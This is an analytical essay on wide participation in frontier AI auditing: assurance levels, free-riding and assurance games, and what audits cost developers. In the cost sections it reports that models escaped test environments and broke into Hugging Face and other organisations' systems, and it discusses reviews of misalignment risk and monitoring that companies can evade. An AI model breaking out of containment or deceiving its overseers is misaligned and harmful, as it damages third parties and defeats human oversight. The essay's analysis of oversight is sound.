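# Wide participation in AI auditing: free-riding, uneven costs and the firms that stay outside

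## What wide participation in AI auditing means and why it is argued for

In an AI audit, an outside party with access to an AI developer's unpublished information checks whether the developer's claims about safety and security are true and whether its practices meet a standard. Other industries have long relied on similar checks. Accountants examine the books of listed companies, and independent laboratories test vacuum cleaner batteries.

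The practice is new in AI. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed this definition in *Frontier AI Auditing* and argued that auditing does some good when a few companies accept it, but brings its full benefit only when the whole industry does. They report that, at the end of 2025, outside assessment of any kind was voluntary and concentrated among a few developers.

The companies in question are frontier developers, which build AI systems at or near the highest level of capability. Brundage and colleagues include those whose general-purpose systems are no more than a year behind the best, so the list changes as the technology advances. They write mainly about developers that keep their models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training) private. Only part of their proposal fits companies that publish the weights.

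### How an audit differs from other tests

An audit needs both independence and inside knowledge, and the more familiar kinds of test usually lack one or the other.

A developer's staff can assess its models with inside knowledge of which versions exist and how they were trained. But the company also wants to ship on time, and Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early. No one outside the company sets the terms of the assessment either. In *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, Kahn (2026) quotes Miles Brundage, who spent seven years at OpenAI, as saying that the companies "kind of write their own rules."

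A public benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that outsiders can run on a released model. The tester may be independent but sees only what a customer sees. The benchmark therefore misses any model that the company uses internally and never sells, and any weakness that the product's filters hide.

A single outside test before release comes closer to an audit. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have run such tests and found faults that developers then fixed before launch. However, the result applies only to the version tested on that date, and may no longer hold if the company later connects the model to new tools or loosens a filter. It also covers only one model, so even an accurate finding about the flagship product can give a false picture of the company if it is running something riskier elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole organisation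 on an ongoing basis, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

Developers have so far kept much of the choice about outside assessment for themselves. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report on practice among the industry body's member firms, describes developers bringing in assessors when they judge it most informative, and at the depth they judge most informative. The report explicitly excludes broader AI auditing.

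### Four levels of assurance

Audits vary in depth, so two companies can both call themselves audited even if one was examined much more closely than the other. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

At AAL-1, the auditor spends a few weeks, sometimes a few months, testing one system through the developer's programming interface, with limited internal information. The auditor can catch dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal, but largely trusts the company's own account. An AAL-2 audit lasts months and also covers company practices: the auditor interviews staff, reads internal safety documents and reruns some of the company's tests. This can expose sloppiness or cherry-picked results, but probably not a secret training run or a well-planned fraud.

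AAL-3 is a standing engagement over several years, with full access to the models and authority to investigate anything. It should reveal most concealment, unless the company has corrupted the monitoring itself. AAL-4 adds tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections, and is designed to catch a company that is actively trying to deceive its auditors. Its intended uses include some as demanding as an agreement between the United States and China.

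In January 2026 they thought only AAL-1 could be achieved immediately. They count a review by METR, an independent evaluator, of a risk report by the AI company Anthropic among its first examples. They expected AAL-2 to become practicable by the middle of 2026, and guessed that the two higher levels would follow in 2027 if serious investment began soon. In line with this timetable, they recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. If every company met only the minimum, each would have had one of its systems examined for a few weeks.

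### Regimes, participation and coverage

A voluntary audit regime lets firms join or leave without legal penalty, while a mandatory one legally requires certain firms to accept audits. Either kind is partial if it leaves some relevant developers unaudited, as when half the industry signs a pledge or a statute's size threshold exempts a small but capable newcomer. Hold-outs are the developers left outside, whether they refuse to take part, are exempt or are beyond the reach of the law.

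Participation means actually undergoing audits, and a promise to do so is weaker evidence of participation than it seems. The six signatories of a White House accord have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company can also undergo an audit but limit it to harmless questions. Brundage and colleagues warn that narrow scopes let organisations "meet commitments in form but not in substance".

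Coverage is the share of the industry that audits reach, and it can be measured by firms, capability or risk. Suppose eight of ten developers accept audits, and the two that refuse run 30% of the most capable systems and, because they are careless, account for 60% of the expected harm. Coverage is then 80% by firms, 70% by capability and 40% by risk. A headline about how many companies have signed up gives coverage by firms, but the public has most reason to care about coverage by risk, which is also by far the hardest to estimate.

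### The argument of January 2026

Brundage and colleagues start with the benefits that a single company can get from outside auditing even if its rivals do nothing. Outsiders question assumptions that a close-knit team has stopped noticing. They also separate the judgement that a model is safe from the commercial interest in releasing it. A developer that expects an outside review may invest in stronger safeguards earlier.

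Auditors can learn more when more companies take part. An auditor who has worked inside several companies can compare them, notice shared faults, and pass on a remedy one of them has found. The best-equipped developer's findings about its most advanced system can help a less capable rival that will face the same danger a year later.

Wide participation is also supposed to discourage companies from lowering their standards to gain a short-term advantage over one another. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes the goal as trust that competitors in an AI race will follow common standards, "so no one can get ahead by cutting corners". Brundage co-founded AVERI, a non-profit, to make auditing "effective and universal".

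Brundage and colleagues warn about partial regimes because audits will always cost something, however efficient they become. If only some firms accept audits, responsible developers risk being at a disadvantage against those that skip the expense, while the public stays exposed to the industry's "weakest links". They do not estimate the size of this risk. They also describe a similar problem where there are no credible audits at all. A careful developer pays for safety work, a careless one spends less and makes similar claims, and buyers cannot tell them apart. Careful sellers then get crowded out, which economists call adverse selection. Finally, an accident at one company can damage all the others. They give the example of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, after which safer operators suffered along with the rest.

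The same authors expect audited developers to gain a competitive edge, because governments and regulated industries will prefer them and insurers may offer better terms to businesses that use their models. Rivals would then join to keep up. This is in tension with another part of the case for wide participation, because if the reward were large enough, going first would not put a responsible firm at a disadvantage and others would join without further pressure. But the authors think markets will probably fall short. Some frontier developers hardly sell to businesses or do not release products at all (they name Safe Superintelligence Inc.), and others may see more profit in cutting corners. Profits in a young industry may also be years away, so it is unclear how much the market can discipline developers. They therefore look to governments as well, and want adoption to spread abroad, above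 all to China, which builds many frontier systems and has less outside assessment.

Many of the people making this argument have a stake in it. Several co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems. AVERI's funders include the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer with its own standards, which auditors could help to enforce, as Brundage told Kahn. These interests are a reason to look closely at the evidence behind each step of the argument, though they don't make it wrong.

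### Where the corner-cutting claim comes from

The 2026 proposal cites only one earlier work for its claim that wide participation discourages corner-cutting. In that work, *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) reasoned from the economics of technological races. All three were then at OpenAI, and Brundage also co-wrote the 2026 proposal, so the cited work is an earlier statement of the same view, not independent confirmation.

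Askell and colleagues describe a race in which several companies are building similar systems and whoever finishes first earns the most. If one company moves resources from safety work to speed, its chance of winning rises and its rivals' chances fall, so the rivals do the same. Each company ends up with roughly the same chance of winning as before, but with a riskier product than any of them wanted. The researchers call this a collective action problem because all would do better if all held back, yet each expects to gain by defecting.

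What a company does in this position depends on how confident it is that the others will be careful, and on four payoffs: what it gains if everyone is careful, what it loses by being careful alone, what it gains by exploiting careful rivals, and how bad the outcome is if nobody is careful. Audits could raise that confidence, because a developer that can see its rivals passing real inspections has less reason to fear being the only careful one. Askell and colleagues include greater openness to oversight among their four strategies for cooperation.

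They acknowledge that the race requires at least a moderate advantage to being first, and they cite research in which latecomers often do better, partly by learning from the leader's spending. To study a worst case, they assume that companies are driven only by profit, though they do not believe this. Firms in their model choose only once, whereas real firms interact repeatedly and can punish one another, which makes cooperation easier. They also ask why drug companies, which have strong reasons to hurry, do not race to the bottom on safety. They think the most likely answer is that regulation, liability and market forces already make unsafe products expensive for those companies.

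The 2019 paper gives a reason to expect racing to erode safety under the conditions it states. The claim that audits would stop this erosion goes further, and it depends on how deep the audits go. On the scale that Brundage and colleagues propose, it takes an AAL-3 audit to detect most corner-cutting. AAL-1, the minimum level they recommend, cannot find gaps between a company's documents and its practice, so a developer who heard that a rival had passed an AAL-1 audit would learn little about whether that rival was secretly cutting corners.

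### Five premises

The case for wide participation needs five things to be true:

1. Audits benefit firms and people beyond the audited firm.
2. Audited firms bear costs that hold-outs avoid.
3. The market does not fully repay those costs.
4. Uneven scrutiny weakens care across the industry.
5. Hold-outs carry a large share of the risk.

The argument depends on these premises, and some could be true while others are false. If an audit helped only the company that bought it, hold-outs could not free-ride, because they would gain nothing from other firms' audits. If customers and insurers repaid the whole cost, careful firms would lose nothing by going first. Careful firms could also lose out while the public is in little danger, because the hold-outs are small and their systems weak. Or audits could cost almost nothing, and one dangerous company might still refuse them. The complaint about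 costs is a reason to make audits cheaper, but only the claim about risk justifies pursuing the last hold-out.

When Brundage and colleagues write that partial participation may disadvantage "responsible" developers, they treat the firms that accept audits as the responsible ones. The two groups may overlap heavily, but they are not the same. An audit can find that a company's safeguards are poor, and it can also miss serious problems. Enron, the American energy company, and Wirecard, the German payments firm, both had auditors before their accounting scandals broke, and Brundage and colleagues cite both as catastrophic failures of auditing. Their two lower assurance levels are unlikely to detect deliberate deception at all. Meanwhile, a careful developer may stay outside because none of its customers ask for an audit, or because it doubts that an auditor can keep its secrets. If careless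 firms buy shallow audits for the label and some careful firms go without, the wrong companies gain the advantage, and signing up more firms for audits of the same depth would not fix that.

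## Free-riding on other firms' audits

A firm free-rides when it benefits from something other firms pay for and contributes nothing itself. Firms that stay out of auditing can free-ride more when more of an audit's value spreads beyond the firm that pays for it.

### Who gains from an audit

Some of the benefits of an audit go only to the audited firm, not to firms that hold out. Brundage and colleagues expect the audited firm to find faults before they become costly incidents, to win over hesitant customers, and to have evidence for a court that it took reasonable care. How much these benefits are worth depends mainly on buyers, investors and insurers.

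Other benefits reach firms that paid nothing, some more easily than others. A developer with no auditor may never learn the lessons that auditors carry from one client to the next. But if audits reveal that a common test misses a dangerous ability, and a standards body publishes a better test, firms that refused audits can use it for free. Those firms also benefit when an audit prevents an accident that would have discredited the whole industry, and nobody can exclude them from that benefit.

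A public good, or collective good, is economists' term for a benefit that can't be reserved for those who paid for it. Audits that prevent an accident also benefit people outside the industry, who might have been its victims. Firms have little financial reason to count that benefit, so even if they all agreed on how much auditing to buy, they might buy less than the public would want.

The evidence for these wider benefits is uneven. The government tests that Brundage and colleagues cite led developers to fix faults in their own models, which helped those firms and their users but not obviously their rivals. For shared reputation, they can point to other industries. In 2008, for example, a scandal over contaminated milk spread distrust across Chinese dairy companies. The nuclear industry offers a more detailed case.

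### Three Mile Island and shared reputation

In 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes a backlash from the public and regulators that hurt the American nuclear industry's profits and slowed its growth. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* also reports more regulation and greater enforcement, which affected careful operators too. According to Trout, anti-nuclear movements in Germany and Switzerland succeeded partly because of major nuclear accidents in other countries.

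Trout's explanation is that customers can observe the reputation of an industry or a firm more easily than the quality of a particular product. A careless firm can therefore benefit from the reputation that careful firms have built, and the careful firms lose business when it has accidents. American nuclear operators came to see themselves as "hostages of each other". Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* recounts how they then raised safety standards across the industry, partly through a peer-review body.

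The American nuclear industry was already in decline before the accident, however. Time's *It's dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten* shows that American orders for new reactors peaked at 41 in 1973 and had fallen to two in 1978. General Electric had received no orders since 1975. The average time to build a plant had risen from about seven years in 1970 to twelve. Five utilities did drop plans for nine plants after the accident, but they would probably have dropped some of them anyway. The case supports the claim that one firm's accident can hurt the rest, but it doesn't provide a reliable estimate of how much.

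A shared reputation can also give firms a reason to keep quiet. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging information about both companies began to come out. Trout reports that other plant owners pressed for a settlement, and the case ended abruptly. AI developers might similarly welcome a rival's audit that fixes a fault in private but fear one that publishes it, since publication may embarrass the whole industry in the short run even if audits protect its reputation in the long run.

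A common stake did not lead the nuclear operators to organise either. From 1975, American law required them to share the cost of a major accident at any plant once the plant's own insurance ran out, but they would pay only after the accident. Trout notes that they created no effective system of self-regulation until after Three Mile Island.

Trout thinks consumers can judge the everyday reliability of AI chatbots fairly well, because reviewers and public benchmarks expose common errors. A company whose chatbot often invents facts will therefore suffer much of the damage itself. The argument from shared reputation is stronger for rare catastrophes, but Trout had no such AI accident to study in 2025 and relied on analogies. Trout works for the AI Underwriting Company and co-wrote the 2026 auditing proposal, so the two papers do not independently support each other.

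### Why a common interest may not be enough

AI developers might not all pay for audits, even if every one of them would gain from a safer industry. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) argued that each member of a group weighs only its own share of the benefit against the cost of contributing. Social scientists had often assumed that people with a common interest would act on it.

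Olson's dictionary entry *collective action* (2008) gives the example of farmers who would all profit from a tariff on imports. One farmer's dues to a lobbying organisation will almost certainly not decide whether the tariff passes, and if it does pass, farmers who paid nothing also get the higher price. Olson concluded that large groups need coercion or "selective incentives", meaning rewards or penalties that depend on whether a member has contributed.

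The theory includes a simple test for when one member will act alone. Let *C* be the cost of providing the benefit, *V* its value to the whole group, and *F* the fraction of that value that goes to one member. The member will pay the entire cost if *F* × *V* is greater than *C*, while the group comes out ahead whenever *V* is greater than *C*. In a wide range of cases, *C* falls between *F* × *V* and *V*, so the benefit is worth having but no single member will buy it.

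Thomas Schelling, another economist, asked what happens when some members of a group contribute and others do not. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) studies either-or choices in which each person's result depends on how many others choose the same way. It opens with professional ice hockey players who still went without helmets after one of them suffered a serious head injury. Some thought a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. One player admitted that going without was foolish, but said that he did it because the others did and that nobody would mind if the league made helmets compulsory.

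Schelling defined *k* as the size of the smallest group whose members do better by cooperating than they would if nobody cooperated. Such a group can be worth joining even though outsiders do better still. Schelling described its members as "resentful of the free riders".

### A worked example with six firms

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Six identical firms each decide whether to accept an audit. An audit costs the audited firm 10 and gives it a private benefit of 2. It also gives all six firms, including the audited one, a shared benefit of 3 each.

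A firm that accepts an audit spends 10 and gets back 3 + 2 = 5, so it loses 5. It loses this amount whatever the other firms do, because their audits are worth the same to it whether or not it accepts one. Yet each audit creates 6 × 3 + 2 = 20 of value across the industry, twice its cost. If all six firms join, each ends up with 18 + 2 − 10 = 10, compared with nothing if none joins.

| Firms audited | Net gain of each audited firm | Net gain of each hold-out | Industry total |
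|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −5 | 3 | 10 |
| 2 | −2 | 6 | 20 |
| 3 | 1 | 9 | 30 |
| 4 | 4 | 12 | 40 |
| 5 | 7 | 15 | 50 |
| 6 | 10 | – | 60 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma with six players, because each firm does better by staying out, but all do worse if all stay out than if all join. Schelling's *k* is three, because three audited firms gain 1 each, whereas two would lose 2 each. When three firms are audited, the hold-outs gain 9 each. An audited firm would do better by leaving, because it would get 6 as one of four hold-outs instead of 1.

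Schelling also showed that a group of cooperators can be too large to attract the rest. Suppose three firms have committed irrevocably. The three hold-outs have 9 each and would have 10 each if they all joined, so they have a reason to make a deal to join together. If four firms have committed, the two hold-outs have 12 each and would have only 10 each if both joined, so they have no reason to make such a deal. The four could threaten to abandon their audits unless the others joined, but they would lose 4 each by doing so, and the hold-outs might not believe the threat.

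The dilemma disappears if the private benefit rises above 7. With its 3 of shared benefit, a firm would then get back more than the 10 its audit costs, so it would join regardless of what the others did. A firm that stayed out would still benefit from other firms' audits for free, but it would do worse than if it joined. Free-riding is therefore a problem only when audits have spillovers and a firm's return from its own audit is too small to cover the cost.

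### When each firm waits for the others

In another version of the example, audits still cost 10 and still give the audited firm a private benefit of 2, but each firm gets a shared benefit of 18 only if all six accept audits. This might happen if customers and governments trusted the industry only once every developer had accepted audits.

If every firm joins, each again gains 10, but a firm that leaves now destroys the shared benefit and ends up with nothing. A firm that joins when no others do pays 10 for a private benefit of 2 and loses 8. Full participation and no participation are therefore both stable, because no firm gains by changing its choice alone. Economists call this an assurance problem, because each firm would join if it were sure the others would.

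If a firm thinks there is a probability *p* that all five others will join, its expected gain from joining is 18*p* − 8, which is positive when *p* is above 4/9, or about 44%. For that probability to exceed 44%, a firm that judges each rival separately and treats their decisions as independent must think each one about 85% likely to join.

The two versions need different remedies. In the free-riding version, a promise to join if the others do will not hold by itself, because once five firms have accepted audits, the sixth gets 10 by keeping its word and 15 by breaking it. Someone has to change the payoffs, with a penalty of more than 5 for staying out or a payment of more than 5 for joining. In the assurance version, breaking the promise would leave the sixth firm 10 worse off. Each firm could sign an agreement that takes effect only when all six have signed, and no penalty would be needed,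 provided that each firm could check that the others' audits were real. Schelling makes the same distinction between better outcomes that hold by themselves once people expect them and outcomes that need coercion or an enforceable contract.

Olson pointed out that a rule requiring unanimity lets each member demand a bribe for its pledge. In the assurance example, the last firm to sign knows that its signature is worth 50 to the other five. Since all six can hold out for a bribe, the agreement may fail even though everyone wants it.

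When it is unclear whether the problem is free-riding or assurance, it is safer to assume free-riding. Penalties for hold-outs would work in both cases, though some of the enforcement would be unnecessary in an assurance problem. With conditional promises in a free-riding problem, firms would sign and then make excuses or undergo audits too shallow to be worth much.

### Which problem AI developers face

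*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) mentions firms that free-ride on others' safety spending and firms that cannot credibly commit to an agreement. A literature review, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), found broad agreement in papers on AI races that competition weakens precautions. It found disagreement mainly about whether developers and states can make cooperation credible and enforceable.

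One way to tell whether free-riding is the problem is to ask whether each additional audit does some good or nearly all the benefit comes with the last one. Lessons and standards improve with each audit, so they fit the free-riding account. Shared reputation is less clear, because a single firm that stays outside can cause an accident that discredits everyone.

Suppose, again only for illustration, that in a given period an unaudited firm has a 10% chance of causing such an accident and an audited firm a 2% chance, independently of the others. The first audit raises the industry's chance of an accident-free period by about 5 percentage points, and the sixth raises it by about 7. That is close to the free-riding version, in which every audit adds the same amount. If the chances are instead 50% and 5%, the first audit adds little more than 1 point and the sixth adds about 35, because an accident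 is very likely until nearly every firm has joined. Developers who believed unaudited rivals were that dangerous would face something closer to an assurance problem.

Market customs could also turn free-riding into something more like an assurance problem, if the private benefit of an audit grows as audits become normal. Suppose that benefit, in the original example, is nothing for a firm that joins alone and rises by 2 for each other audited firm. Three audited firms then gain 3 each, but a fourth would get 8 by joining and 9 by staying out. Once four have committed, a fifth gets 13 by joining and 12 by staying out, so it joins, and the sixth follows. Schelling described this mixed case, in which a small group can benefit from cooperating but only a larger one can bring in everybody else. Penalties or payments might then be needed only until the fourth firm had joined.

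Trout identifies two collective action problems for frontier AI, neither of which is assurance. The first is free-riding by self-interested firms, each of which can cut corners on safety while its competitors bear most of the damage to the industry's reputation. The second is the unilateralist's curse, which can arise even among firms that want only to do good. If several well-meaning developers each judge separately whether a system is safe to release, the one that most underestimates the danger is the most likely to release it. Trout imagines an idealistic founder who believes the problem of controlling a superhuman system is solved, dismisses the few outsiders able to see the work, and releases the system.

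The danger grows with the number of independent decisions. If each of six developers has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous system is safe, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one does so is about 47%. Promises among rivals would not help much, because the mistaken developer sincerely believes the system is safe and may see no need for an audit. An outside check would help if it had enough access to find the error and there were some way to stop the release. An audit could provide that check, but a firm may refuse one because it is overconfident, rather than because it wants to let others pay.

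On balance, free-riding is the better starting assumption for lessons, standards and moderate risks to reputation. Assurance that other firms will join matters more if buyers come to treat audits as normal, or if one careless firm is likely to ruin things for everyone. Nobody has measured the payoffs that would settle the question, and they may differ between developers. A company that expects government contracts may join if it knows its rivals will, while one with nothing to sell may join only if it faces a penalty for staying out.

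### Could the largest firms provide the benefit alone?

Frontier AI has few developers, some of them very large. Olson was most pessimistic about large groups, where no one notices whether a particular member contributes. Elinor Ostrom notes that his argument became known as the "zero contribution thesis", but Olson exempted small groups from it. In some small groups, which he calls "privileged", at least one member gains so much that it would pay the whole cost alone. If the largest AI developers are in this position, perhaps it does not matter whether other firms hold out.

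In the six-firm example, suppose the largest firm gains 9 from each audit instead of 3, because it has three times as much business to lose in a scandal. Its own audit now brings it 9 + 2 − 10 = 1, so it joins without encouragement. The other five still lose 5 by joining, so they stay out and collect 3 each. Olson called this pattern the "exploitation" of the great by the small. It would explain why only a few developers had accepted much outside assessment by the end of 2025, but those developers may simply have found shallow assessments cheap, or useful for their own purposes.

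The objection explains why some firms accept audits voluntarily, but not how the others would come to be audited. A rich shipowner can pay for a whole lighthouse, a standard public good, and every ship will see the light, but a rich AI developer can commission an audit only of itself. In the example, the developer gets 9 of shared benefit from its own audit and misses out on another 45 from the five audits that do not happen.

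The large firm could offer to pay its rivals to be audited. Each rival's audit is worth 9 to the large firm and costs the rival a net 5, so a payment of 6 would leave both better off. But the large firm would be giving money to its competitors, and each rival would have a reason to hold out for more. Trout lists distrust between competitors and the need to comply with antitrust law among the obstacles to this kind of coordination.

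Even a firm willing to pay for its own audit will probably choose a shallower one than would be best for everyone else. Olson showed that a group member acting alone adds to a collective good only until its own share of the extra benefit equals the extra cost. The large firm in the example gets 9 of the 24 units of shared benefit from each audit. Leaving private benefits aside, it would pay for a more thorough audit only if each additional unit of cost brought the industry at least 2.7 units of benefit, so it would pass up improvements that returned twice their cost.

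If no developer gains enough to act alone, the group may still be small enough for each to notice what the others do. Olson called such groups "intermediate" and thought theory could not predict whether they would succeed. Their members can bargain, and a firm may contribute because it fears that the others would stop if it refused. In his dictionary entry, Olson was fairly hopeful about small groups that have time to negotiate, but he warned that overcoming the difficulties usually takes quite some time. A bargain among today's frontier developers might need renegotiating as soon as a new company caught up with them.

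## What an audit costs the firm that accepts it

In the six-firm example, an audit cost each firm 10, a number chosen for convenience. In a real audit, a developer pays the auditor's fee and provides staff time and computing. The audit may also delay a release, put secrets at risk and leave the company with a record of its failings. A careful developer would test its models and keep records anyway, so only the burden the audit adds puts it at a disadvantage against hold-outs.

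A deeper audit raises most of these costs, while practice and automation lower some of them. The table shows the likely direction of each change, inferred from what each assurance level requires rather than measured.

| Cost | With a deeper audit | With repetition or automation |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | Rise | Fall as the auditor gets to know the firm, unless standards tighten |
| Staff time and computing | Rise | Fall if the firm can reuse records and tests |
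| Delay to a release | Rises if the release has to wait | Falls, above all if the auditor is already inside |
| Leakage of secrets | Risk rises | Automation can limit what people see, but each new audit is another chance to leak |
| Legal and reputational exposure | Rises as auditors find more | Falls if earlier findings led to repairs |

### Fees, staff time and computing

Developers usually give assessors access under individually negotiated contracts, and Brundage and colleagues note that the public rarely sees the terms. This makes fees hard to establish. The memo *AI Audits*, which compares audit rules in the European Union and four American states, discusses compliance costs but gives no price for an audit. Some assessments have no fee. The evaluator METR (2026), for example, examined Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release under an unpaid agreement.

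Under an arrangement with Anthropic, the consulting firm Accenture will place evaluators inside Anthropic to attack its newest models and test their safeguards. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic's share can stand in for the price of a very expensive audit, though it isn't an actual audit price, since Accenture is investing too. Spread evenly, $1 billion is $200 million a year, or 0.5% of revenue for a developer that takes in $10 billion a quarter.

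The objection that fees are trivial looks right for the largest developers. Such a company is unlikely to fall behind its competitors because it spent 0.5% of its revenue on an audit, and most audits should cost far less. If audits do put these companies at a real disadvantage, the reason must be one of the other burdens an audit imposes.

Staff time is probably not the main cost at the lower assurance levels. For the Mythos 5.1 evaluation, Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and provided a staff member for an interview. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. A large company can spare the time for that, although the few people who know the answers may also be trying to finish the next model. An AAL-2 audit, with its months of interviews and repeated tests, would take more of their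 time. It would also use computing power that the company could otherwise use to train models or serve customers.

Automation can make some of this work much cheaper. After models broke into outside systems during security tests, Anthropic searched its records for similar cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a two-stage scan of about 481 million transcripts. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, and the company's model Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. People could not have read so many. But an earlier automated search had missed a set of relevant transcripts, so someone still needs to check what an automated search covered.

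Overlapping rules raise costs. *AI Audits* describes developers' complaint that different definitions, deadlines and publication rules make them present the same evidence several times. The memo proposes a single file for each model that every regulator would accept.

### Delay to a release

Anthropic gave METR ten working days of access to Mythos 5.1 through its programming interface. If a release has to wait for such a test, the delay can cost more than the audit. Suppose a new model would add $5 million a day to a company's profit, and an audit costs $15 million in fees, staff time and computing. A three-day delay would cost as much as the audit, and a two-week delay would cost $70 million.

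The loss is that large only if customers go elsewhere in the meantime. If they wait, the company gets most of the money two weeks later. Ten days of access also doesn't have to cause ten days of delay, because an evaluator can work while the company runs its own tests.

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, listed delaying the Mythos model among safety measures that were very costly to the company. Although Amodei was answering a critic and had a reason to stress Anthropic's sacrifices, the claim is plausible for a company in a close race. It supports the view that delay is expensive, but it doesn't show that audits cause delay, since Amodei presented this one as Anthropic's own decision.

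Repairing a fault found in an audit can put a company at a disadvantage, even though one could blame the delay on the fault and not the audit. If the repair takes a month, a rival with the same fault that had refused an audit might not know about it and would release on time.

A months-long AAL-2 audit before every release would be a heavy burden in an industry that replaces its models several times a year. A standing auditor at AAL-3 would look more closely but might cause less delay, because it would already know the company and could follow a model through training. In its June progress report, METR (2026) describes company-wide assessments that evaluators can run periodically instead of at each release. The delay therefore depends less on the depth of an audit than on whether a release has to wait for it. A rule that makes approval a condition of release would cause much more delay than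 one that requires an annual audit.

### Secrets that leave the company

Auditors need to see information that rivals would like to have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists computing and training details as examples of commercially sensitive information that the company cannot publish. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a team from METR access close to an employee's. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team has six members and the company cannot veto what they publish.

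However, Anthropic can still remove confidential material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to keep rivals from using its confidential details to speed up their own work. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to say whether they depended on redacted evidence. The redactions protected the company's secrets, but much of the burden fell on the public, who had to take more of METR's reasoning on trust.

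Deeper audits put more of a firm's confidential information at risk. The risk also grows when an auditor has several clients, because the auditor could carry trade secrets between them, just as advocates of wide auditing hope auditors will carry safety lessons. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. They suggest that an AI system could summarise material too sensitive even for that.

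Governments are another possible source of leaks. *AI Audits* explains that American public-records laws presume that the public may see whatever an agency holds. Exceptions protect trade secrets, but agencies must release any material they can separate from those secrets. Hold-outs that hand over nothing avoid this risk. No one knows how large it is, since one serious leak could cost a developer more than years of fees, and careful handling might prevent any leaks.

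### Problems on record

An audit can also leave a company with a published account of its weaknesses. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes examined Anthropic's case that misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims their developer did not intend, posed little risk of catastrophe. They tentatively agreed, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

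The October review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto it or redact any part, but did neither. A similar criticism had appeared in May, when METR (2026) published its finding that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic still announced wider access for METR five days before the October review appeared. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk had been low, but found it plausible that the company's July models had crossed an early warning threshold.

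Anthropic kept inviting the same critic back, so it evidently found the embarrassment bearable. But it may be unusual, because its strategy, as Amodei describes it, is to show that a company can build AI responsibly, and being seen to accept criticism helps with that. Developers that expect a bad review to hurt them more are less likely to commission one.

Legal trouble could harm a firm more than embarrassment. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then checked its own records and disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, it found a fourth case in a set that its earlier check had missed. An audit did not uncover the first three cases, but the fourth shows how preparing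 for outside scrutiny can add to what a company has to admit.

Official inquiries followed. CBS News reported in October that the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, had subpoenaed both companies. According to Axios, Anthropic said the inquiry could impose significant costs and change how it designs its models. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November. In December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies.

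Other developers could conclude that it is safer not to look for breaches. In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue that the public knows about the breaches only because the companies chose to reveal them, and that no independent institution would have discovered them. Both authors support a bill to license independent verifiers, and they make this argument to show why such verifiers are needed. But if they are right, a company that had kept quiet might have avoided the inquiries.

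The inquiries can also be read as a response to the breaches themselves. California alleges that OpenAI's inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable, and The Next Web reported that the European Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models. If the inquiries are about the companies' conduct, an audit that prevents a breach lowers a company's legal costs, and a developer with good safeguards has much less to fear from being open.

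Suppose a fault costs a company 100 if it reports the fault itself and 150 if someone else discovers it later. Staying silent costs less on average if the chance of discovery is below two-thirds. If finding the fault early also lets the company prevent damage worth 25, that threshold falls to one-half. The legal cost of an audit is therefore highest for companies whose faults would probably have stayed hidden.

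OpenAI was unlikely to keep its breach hidden, because Hugging Face's security team had noticed suspicious activity. California's lawsuit is therefore weak evidence that openness brings punishment. Anthropic's case is stronger evidence, because nobody had detected its breaches when they happened. The breaches created the legal risk for both companies, but Anthropic probably has to answer for its own partly because it disclosed them.

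### Two cost asymmetries

Arguments about the burden of audits often mix the comparison between an audited firm and an unaudited rival with the comparison between small and large audited firms.

| Firm | Yearly revenue | Cost of an audit | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | $40 billion | $15 million | 0.04% |
| Small | $200 million | $5 million | 2.5% |

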